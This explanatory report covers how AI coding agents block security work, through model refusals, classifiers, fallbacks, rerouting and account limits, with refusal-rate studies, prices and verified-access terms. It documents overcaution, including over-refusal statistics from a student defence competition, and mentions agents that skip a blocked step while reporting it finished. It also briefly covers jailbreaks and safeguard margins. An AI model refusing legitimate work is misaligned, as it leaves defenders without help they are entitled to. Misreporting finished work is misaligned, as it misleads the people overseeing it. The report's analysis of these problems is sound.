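# Refusals of security work and competition among AI coding agents

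## How a coding agent refuses security work

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps. A developer types a request in plain English, and the agent edits the relevant files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from its rival OpenAI. A good part of the work developers give them involves security, such as checking a login page for flaws, working out how someone broke into a server, or fixing a vulnerability before anyone exploits it.

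Coding agents sometimes refuse security work because an attacker could send the same request word for word, and the company running the model usually cannot tell who is asking or who owns the code. Anthropic and OpenAI both block some security requests for this reason, and both acknowledge that they also block legitimate work. A blocked customer can drop the task, apply for looser safeguards, or use another company's model. How strict a company can be without losing too much business depends partly on how often customers switch to another company's model.

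### The model and the harness

Every coding agent contains a model, the AI that produces the text and code, and a harness, the program that gives the model files, tools and instructions and carries out the commands it generates. The model usually runs on its maker's computers. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the web page for the company's security products, lists its models and "the Codex harness" separately.

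One harness can often run several companies' models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a model-testing harness in which the user specifies both the maker and the model in a single command-line option. Changing the model in Codex takes one command or one line in a settings file, according to the independent guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Switching can therefore take only minutes for someone who already has an account with a second provider.

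When another model takes over from a Claude model partway through a job, it often cannot read the reasoning the Claude model recorded as it worked. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of Claude Fable 5.1, whose reasoning only Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 can read. Any other model that takes over gets the conversation without that reasoning.

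### Four ways a request fails

A refusal is any outcome in which a safety rule prevents the model the user chose from doing the task. Refusals can be obvious or look almost like success.

The simplest refusals come from the model's own training. OpenAI trains its models to turn down clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example. The user sees an ordinary reply declining to help. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes these replies as standard text, so the harness receives no code marking them as refusals. The training has to separate tasks that look alike. In the safety document for GPT-5-Codex, a coding model from September 2025, OpenAI warned that protection against malware could hinder legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as engineering on the kernel, the innermost part of an operating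 system.

A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that checks requests and outputs and can stop the main model. A Claude Code user blocked by one reproduced the error message in the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Besides the words in the title, the message contained a link to an application for looser safeguards and a command for switching to an older Claude model. When a classifier blocks a program that uses Claude through the API, the interface for software, the program receives a formally successful response with the label "refusal" and the category "cyber". If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to discard the part already received. According to an OpenAI help page, Codex users of the GPT-5.6 models could see a notice about additional safety checks and, after a delay,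 either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes delayed and withheld answers.

A fallback sends the flagged request to an older or less capable model. Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, do this by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, notifies the user of the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers using the API have to set up the fallback themselves. They can name up to three substitutes, any of which may also refuse. For about an hour after a fallback,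 the API can send later turns of that conversation straight to the substitute.

OpenAI calls sending a flagged request to a different model "rerouting". According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, in April 2026 Codex rerouted flagged requests to GPT-5.2, showed a notice in the product, and recorded the substitute model's name in the logs. OpenAI still says that approved security customers may encounter rerouting.

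The broadest refusals apply to a whole account. According to the same Codex guide, after repeated flags, GPT-5.2 answered all of a user's requests until the user qualified for looser safeguards or the restriction lifted. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI could run its additional checks on every request from an account after a burst of activity that its systems classified as risky, including requests unrelated to security. The later help page does not mention this. However, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still describes account-level limits for the API. The company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models, and the customer's software then receives the error code "cyber_policy". If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

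Ordinary development work can trigger automated enforcement against cyber abuse. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described enforcement connected with work on an export tool, which let logged-in users move account records between systems belonging to the same company. Data thieves also move records out of systems, and that resemblance may have been enough to trigger the enforcement.

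### Text the user never typed

A coding agent finds most of the text it reads on its own. Suppose a company asks one why a server failed overnight. The agent opens the server's log, which contains the commands an intruder ran. Those lines go to the model as part of its next request, and the classifier checks them along with everything else. According to Anthropic, the checks cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so a request can be blocked because of content the user did not write. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained in June 2026 that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media.

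Anthropic has reason to check so widely, because a dangerous task is just as dangerous when it appears in a file. But flagged text stays in the conversation, which the agent sends to the model again at each step. Anthropic warns that users who return to the stronger model may fall back again for this reason.

### One request, several levels of risk

Security specialists call work "dual-use" when it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which asks for flaws that an attacker could use. The sender may be planning to fix the flaws or to break in. The problem becomes serious when the request also asks for proof, as in "scan my repository for vulnerabilities and prove the worst one is real" (a repository is the store of a project's code).

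The agent first reads the code, as it would for any job, and then looks for flaws. A list of flaws could help attackers or defenders, but Anthropic agrees with a long-held view in the security community that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* therefore says that users can scan source code with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and sort the findings by urgency.

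The risk rises when the user asks the agent to prove that the flaw is real, because the agent then typically has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not want. Defenders need this because scanners raise false alarms, and a working exploit confirms the flaw. Until this step the agent has only described a weakness, but the exploit is a tool that may be most of an attack. Writing the patch afterwards is harmless again. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation on Fable, and on Opus 5 and 5.5 such a request may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. An agent can therefore work on a single request for an hour without trouble and fail near the end.

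The word "my" in a request doesn't show that the user owns the software, because anyone can type it. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful exploit work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, but a classifier reading a request has little evidence of either. The Opus rules seem to use access to source code as a rough substitute for that evidence. They allow scans of source code but may divert scans of binaries, the compiled form in which companies ship programs. Owners normally have the source, while outsiders often have only the binary. Source access doesn't help identify the owner of open-source software, because everyone has the source.

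Proving that a vulnerability can be exploited does not always add danger beyond finding it. In June 2026 Anthropic examined a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write a demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An exploit for an easy flaw gives attackers little they did not already have, but a very obscure flaw can be very valuable to them even before anyone has written an exploit. Anthropic therefore also tries to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.

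### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

Anthropic published its sorting of security work in mid-2026, for the classifiers on Fable 5. It has four categories:

- Prohibited uses offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and running command-and-control servers, the machines from which an attacker steers infected computers. Anthropic intends to block all of these.
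- High-risk dual use covers daily work for some professionals that is also what an intruder does. Examples are penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find the weak points, and exploit development. Anthropic expects to block these on Fable until it has better ways of limiting them to known good actors.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to go through but still blocks what it calls "a large fraction".
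- Benign uses have little or no potential for abuse. Anthropic's examples include log analysis and incident response, the work of investigating and containing an attack. It does not intend to block them and counts any blocks as likely false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier flags as harmful.

By this list, the company whose agent had trouble with an intruder's commands in a log was doing benign work. But Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques it prohibits, such as evading antivirus software. It also lists analyzing malware as benign, yet an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the page on its scheme for approved security users, warned that classifiers on the general models might interrupt that work. The Opus and Sonnet models had a simpler rule for a time. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and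 Sonnet* lists only prohibited and high-risk uses as blocked.

Some blocks on harmless work are mistakes, but many result from where Anthropic chooses to set its classifier's cutoff. Security requests range from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, and a classifier cannot place each one exactly. A cutoff set right where the danger begins would let through dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are, so Anthropic sets it closer to the safe end. The probably harmless requests that this blocks make up the safety margin. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards. A minor jailbreak may get the user help with a request inside the margin without unlocking the dangerous ones beyond it.

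Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Over-refusal means refusing requests that the provider's own policy is meant to allow or that carry little risk. It therefore includes many blocks that are not malfunctions from Anthropic's point of view.

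A wide margin need not be permanent, because a more accurate classifier can give the same protection with fewer false positives. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 achieved this in November 2026, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than the previous version in early testing and safeguards it describes as equally robust (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

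### The main products in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both now sell strong security abilities at more than one level of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model; Fable is the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. OpenAI sorts approved customers into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. At launch, its GPT-6 Astra allowed secure code review but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's control.

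| Model | Maker and country | Weights | Treatment of flagged security requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | Closed | Pogorelec reports blocks on penetration testing and exploit generation, with Opus 4.8 answering instead |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | Anthropic allows source-code scanning; exploit generation, penetration testing and binary scanning may fall back to Opus 4.8 |
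| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, US | Closed | Anthropic loosens the safeguards by tier for approved users; extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses stay prohibited |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request; only Daybreak Red brings fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, US | Closed | OpenAI applies standard safeguards, with fewer refusals for users approved for Daybreak Blue |
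| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI, US | Closed | OpenAI limits the model to Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval; some safeguards remain |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI, China | Open | On a user's own machines, no classifier run by the maker checks requests; refusals learned in training remain |

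## How often legitimate security work is blocked

Published rates for blocked security work range from under 5% to nearly 100%, mostly because they measure different things. Anthropic counts all sessions, including those where people never ask about security. Outside testers have counted single requests, benchmark tasks and specialist questions. One of the most detailed outside counts comes from a student competition.

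### Requests from a student competition

At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 request-reply pairs from the contest. The contest was sanctioned and the students were defending, so every refusal is an over-refusal.

The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Overall, the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

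Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means configuring a system to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, but none for log analysis. The text of the paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% could be based on a small number of requests.

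Campbell and colleagues also compared requests that contained any of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", with requests that contained none. The models refused 30.5% of the requests with such a word and 11.2% of the others. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted the requests by keyword and did not match them in pairs, so the groups may also differ in what the students were asking for.

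The keywords explain only a small part of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained one of the words, and that these requests accounted for about 37 of the 291 refusals. Programs trained to predict refusals were also scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program given only the keywords and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words.

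The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned the defending team, the contest or some other sign of authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. When these requests were rewritten without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the keyword comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the drop could partly reflect random variation between runs, and the paper doesn't describe a rerun of the original wording. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation appears to be based on only about ten requests.

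Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often falsely claim to have permission.

The refusal counts are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers used a program that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help", and three of them read 200 replies to check it. The program had marked 50% of those replies as refusals and the readers only 35%, so the researchers describe their rates as upper bounds. But the errors may cancel out in the overall rate. The program and the readers disagreed on 20% of the replies, which works out at about 35 false alarms and 5 missed refusals. Unmarked replies outnumber marked ones by seven to one in the full set, so a few missed refusals per hundred unmarked replies could offset the false alarms. If the same error rates held throughout,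 the overall rate would stay near 12%, the rate for hardening would fall from 43.8% to about 31%, and the keyword ratio would fall from 2.72 to about 2.

### How far the results apply to agents in late 2026

The exact rates are weak evidence about current agents, because all three models date from 2024 and answered single questions without reading files or running commands. They refused in ordinary replies, whereas separate classifiers produce many of the blocks on Fable. Models' own refusal behavior has also changed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests among recent models, although that result covers all kinds of requests, not security in particular. The student data therefore does not show how the three companies rank today.

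Defenders and their agents still work with the same language as attackers, so the difficulty remains. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals do more damage when the user is an agent rather than a person. A person can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished. They did not test agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI now attach notices and error codes to many blocks, which should make some of these failures easier to spot.

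The paper also warns that agents often run under standing instructions that describe them as authorised, which might raise their refusal rate. This is plausible but needs testing on current models. Verified access avoids part of the problem because the company checks the customer's identity and purpose, so the model doesn't have to rely on a claim of authorisation in the prompt.

### Which requests should go through

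A refusal rate is hard to judge without some view of which requests a model ought to answer. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, offer a way of deciding. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. Security experts wrote sample requests, rated them, and looked for pairs with the same ratings that a sensible policy might still treat differently. They added or refined dimensions until they found no obvious pairs left, and ended with five:

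- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's work that the answer would do.
- Offensive risk is the harm the attack could cause, from negligible to catastrophic.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the answer, from that of a layperson to that of someone with ten or more years in security.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the user's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such a request in normal work.

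The steps in the paper's scale for offensive action contribution roughly match those in Anthropic's rules for Fable and Opus. Searching for common vulnerabilities contributes a little to an attack, while writing an exploit is the main technical work. An agent that also finds and attacks targets has done nearly all the work.

The framework lets each company decide which requests to refuse. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies. The strictest, which they say would certainly be too restrictive, allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It refuses one of their examples, a fairly common type of request with significant defensive benefit and medium offensive risk, which the other two policies allow. Blocking that request would be a false positive under those two policies but not under the strictest, so companies' false-positive rates are comparable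 only if their policies are similar.

The researchers also found that three leading models, which they do not name, behaved inconsistently. They gave the models two versions of a request to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the access logs. Both asked for the same actions, but the models refused only the version that opened with a malicious purpose. The experts had rated these actions as a medium risk with limited defensive benefit. Yet the same models refused a request to harvest users' posts from websites that try to keep bots out. The examples were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often models are inconsistent, but they show that a model can be too strict with some requests and too lenient with others.

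Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and authority, while Linder and colleagues would set stated intent aside and judge the technical content. For an anonymous user, Linder and colleagues have the better argument, because an attacker can easily lie about their purpose. On their approach, a student's claim to be on the defending team should not affect the decision. However, experts sometimes rate the same request differently under their framework, and because it judges each request alone, it can miss an attack spread over several. The framework leaves room for looser rules for users whose identity a company has checked, which would give Campbell and colleagues much of what they want.

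### Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with twenty. The average includes sessions on finance or office work, and the safeguards covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as security. The figure also predates Fable 5's return on 1 July with the stricter classifier, which Montti reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (2026).

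An average under 5% could still mean frequent interruptions for security specialists. Suppose 10% of sessions involve security work and all the blocks fall on those sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, 100 would involve security, and 50 of those, or half, would be affected. With that 10% share, the actual figure would be lower, because the real average was below 5% and some blocks fell on biology and other subjects. If security made up 20% of sessions, at most a quarter of security sessions would be affected, and if it made up 5%, all of them could be.

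Outside testers recorded much higher rates on difficult or specialised tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several of their counts from June 2026:

- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
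- Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

None of these figures measures how often everyday security work is blocked. Benchmarks contain far more specialist questions than ordinary use does, and the article doesn't separate harmless security questions from dangerous ones. But the Vals AI result suggests that 5% is too low an estimate of the risk of being blocked when asking a security question. The near-100% figure may well have been closer in June, at least for advanced work.

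### How much of the blocking was about biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a narrower classifier in August. The company had rewritten its rules for which biology content to block and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

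Fallbacks of all kinds reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. If biology caused a share *b* of a product's fallbacks and the update removed 85% of those, the total should fall by 0.85 × *b*, so dividing each fall by 0.85 gives a rough estimate of biology's share before the update.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before the update | Share from other causes |
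|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 92% |

On these figures, about four-fifths of the fallbacks in Claude Code were unrelated to biology before the update, and about 96% would have been after it. Security was probably the largest other cause in a coding tool, but checks against copying the model also contributed. A developer using Claude Code would have noticed little change in August, while someone asking about a blood test on Claude.ai would have seen a big improvement.

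The calculation assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in each product, that nothing else changed, and that usage stayed the same. The sourcing for the product totals is also weaker than for the 85%. In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a cut in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If biology fallbacks in Claude Code fell by only 50% overall, biology would have caused 34% of fallbacks there before the change, and other causes would still have accounted for about two-thirds.

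The same figures lower the earlier bound a little. If the safeguards affected 5% of Claude Code sessions, matching the average, and a fifth of those involved biology, they could have affected at most 40% of security sessions, again assuming that security work made up 10% of all sessions.

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Blocks on security work fell in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. It also says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", which is a different claim. Anthropic had started to allow Fable to look for vulnerabilities, so some of the decline came from this rule change rather than from any improvement in the classifier's accuracy. Fable 5.1 still handed penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability scans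 of compiled programs to Opus models.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a hint of how much ordinary coding work the safeguards still affected. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Opus 4.8 took over the tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, attributes the 5.1-point gap to safeguards firing on tasks that had no cybersecurity content. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they intervened on at least 5% of the tasks, and probably more, because Opus 4.8 would have completed some of the tasks it took over.

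In November, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by a further 60%. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic measured this against Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, another of its products. Biology blocks fell by about 40%, and blocks overall by about 55%. If cybersecurity and biology were the only two categories, the overall fall implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The percentages are rounded, so the true share could be quite different.

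Together, the two updates could have removed most of the security blocks that Fable 5 users saw over the summer. The first 60% cut would leave 40 of every 100 blocks, and the second would leave 16. This estimate is rough because the September figure was an average per Claude Code session, while the November one covered three products. Calculating a block rate for Fable 5.2 would also require knowing how often Fable 5 blocked security work. All these figures are Anthropic's, for its own models, and they do not show whether its agents now block more than OpenAI's or an open-weight model.

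A company can block less legitimate work by blocking fewer requests of every kind, so the reductions mean more alongside evidence about harmful requests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. It also reported that a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many kinds of request), although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec gives only Anthropic's assurance of equal robustness, with no figure for how many harmful requests got through.

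## What a blocked request costs the customer

When a safety rule stops a security request, the customer usually pays little or nothing in fees but loses more in working time. Getting looser safeguards also requires an application, a wait and sometimes a change to the rules on who may store the customer's data.

### What appears on the bill

Companies that sell models through an API charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text it reads. In June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for a request refused before any output, whatever the reason. The request also did not count against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period.

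Anthropic has since begun to charge for early refusals of requests about biology, requests about developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Early refusals of security requests are still free, but they now count against rate limits. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that the charged categories were the ones with few false positives as of September 2026.

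The same charge on security requests would also fall on many legitimate customers. The exemption therefore suggests that Anthropic's security classifier was still making many mistakes in September. Anthropic says it may change the list as it measures false positives, so if the security classifier becomes more accurate, customers could be charged for its remaining mistakes.

In every category, a customer whose request is blocked partway through an answer pays for the input and the output up to that point, and normally has to discard the output. On Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a block after 100,000 tokens of new code and 10,000 tokens of answer would cost $1.50. Customers who have set up automatic fallback and receive the answer as a stream keep the partial output, because the substitute model continues from it.

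The customer pays extra for the substitute model's answer, at that model's rates. Coding agents send the whole conversation again at each step, so AI companies store a processed copy and charge much less for rereading it. A substitute model can't use the first model's copy and has to store its own. Storing a 200,000-token conversation would cost $1.25 at the Opus 5 rate in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. Anthropic gives a credit to cover this cost, and the customer then pays only for text that is new in the retry, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the credit within five minutes and send exactly the same request. Batched requests earn no credit, and neither do refusals by the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

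Developers also have to prepare for blocked requests. Because the API labels a refusal as a successful response, ordinary error monitoring misses it, so Anthropic advises developers to record refusals separately. They have to set up fallback again for subagents, the extra agents that a main agent launches to share its work. If the substitute model has reached its own rate limit, the customer still gets the refusal.

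OpenAI has no comparable published rule. Its enterprise rate card bases charges on the model used and the tokens consumed, so OpenAI would presumably bill a rerouted request at the substitute model's rate. When OpenAI withholds an answer after its additional checks, no tokens reach the user, according to its *Safety checks*, but OpenAI does not state there whether the customer pays for any hidden tokens.

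In December 2024, a user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests* that OpenAI had billed them over $100 after flagging and rejecting several batches of maths questions. This is a single complaint from two years ago, so it is weak evidence about billing today.

### Token and subscription prices

In a sample job for comparing prices, an agent takes 40 steps to find and fix a flaw. It reads 100,000 tokens of new material, rereads 2 million tokens of stored conversation and writes 30,000 tokens. The table gives API prices in dollars per million tokens for September 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The Fable prices come from eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, the Opus prices from Anthropic's price list and the rest from OpenAI. The last column includes the charge for storing the new material.

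| Model | Input | Output | Rereading stored input | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $2.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $4.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $0.95 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | $12.50 | $75.00 | $1.25 | $6.31 |

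Real bills would differ, because models need different numbers of tokens and steps for the same job. Opus 5.5 has a lower input price than Opus 5, at $4 per million tokens. That figure follows from Anthropic's charge of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored input, which it describes as 5% of the standard input price. Customers who can wait for results can send requests in batches and pay half, but Anthropic's automatic fallback does not work for batches.

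The main open-weight alternatives are Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, and DeepSeek, all Chinese. Customers can pay a hosting company by the token to use them or run them on their own machines. Even if the model were free, switching from Fable 5.1 would save at most $3.25 in tokens on the sample job. That adds up over thousands of jobs, but it equals about two minutes of work by a developer who costs $100 an hour.

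Running a model on one's own machines saves money only at high volume, because the machines cost the same whether or not they are busy. If suitable machines cost $10,000 a month, a customer would have to move about 3,100 sample jobs a month from Fable 5.1, or about 10,500 from GPT-6 Sol, to break even. Customers with fewer jobs may still do it for other reasons, such as avoiding the provider's classifiers or keeping their data in-house.

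Many developers pay for a subscription rather than by the token, so their monthly fee stays the same however many tasks the agent refuses. ChatGPT's $100 and $200 Pro plans both include GPT-6 Astra up to a message cap, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Anthropic lets subscribers to its Max and Ultra plans spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, while those on the cheaper Pro plan have to buy usage credits for it.

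Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price per completed task, CloudZero reported. Brockman was defending an expensive model, but the measure also suits refusals, because a cheap model is poor value if it doesn't do the task.

### Anthropic's terms for verified access

Anthropic revised its scheme for verified access, the Cyber Verification Program, on 6 October 2026. It previously had one tier, covering Sonnet 5 and three Opus models. It now has three, each covering Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. An older Anthropic help page still describes Opus 5.5 as outside the programme, but the October terms supersede it.

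| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
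| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Customers can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the programme. Individuals who apply must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team has to document its company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work, which rules out a lone freelancer.

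To protect their accounts, Defense Access applicants must also use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is the password a program uses to reach the model, and anyone who stole one from an approved customer could use the model with looser safeguards. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives credentials that soon expire. A company with many automated jobs may spend longer replacing its long-lived keys than applying. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

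Some companies will find the rules on data harder to accept. Anthropic stores the data of everyone in the programme by default to look for misuse. The stronger models already came with a similar condition. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would keep all traffic to those two models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts ruled out retention. Anthropic now exempts some organisations from retention when they use the programme for internal work. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Without an exemption, a company that has promised its clients not to let outsiders store their data may be unable to join.

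The two-day and two-week waits are targets, and Anthropic says heavy demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, as well as independent bug-bounty research. Each service for clients needs a second approval, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. Anthropic accepts services in which the customer's staff use Claude and give clients only finished work they have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products in which clients can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet products that let clients write their own prompts. A penetration-testing firm works mostly for clients, so it could wait three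 weeks if the two reviews happen one after the other and both meet their targets. Anthropic can remove a customer's access for using it on client work without the second approval.

Approved customers still have some requests blocked. Anthropic warns that refusals and classifier mistakes can occur in every tier, and the programme does not loosen safeguards on biology or other subjects. On the API, a company that exceeds its Red Team or Specialized user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

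### OpenAI's terms for verified access

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* showed what each level of access in the company's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme allowed. When asked for a working demonstration of a published security flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help. For an approved user, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, wrote the demonstration and tried it on a live system.

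OpenAI now offers Daybreak Blue to individuals and organisations for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

A customer who gets Blue may still find the newest models as strict as before, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Individuals therefore must choose between OpenAI's strongest models and looser safeguards.

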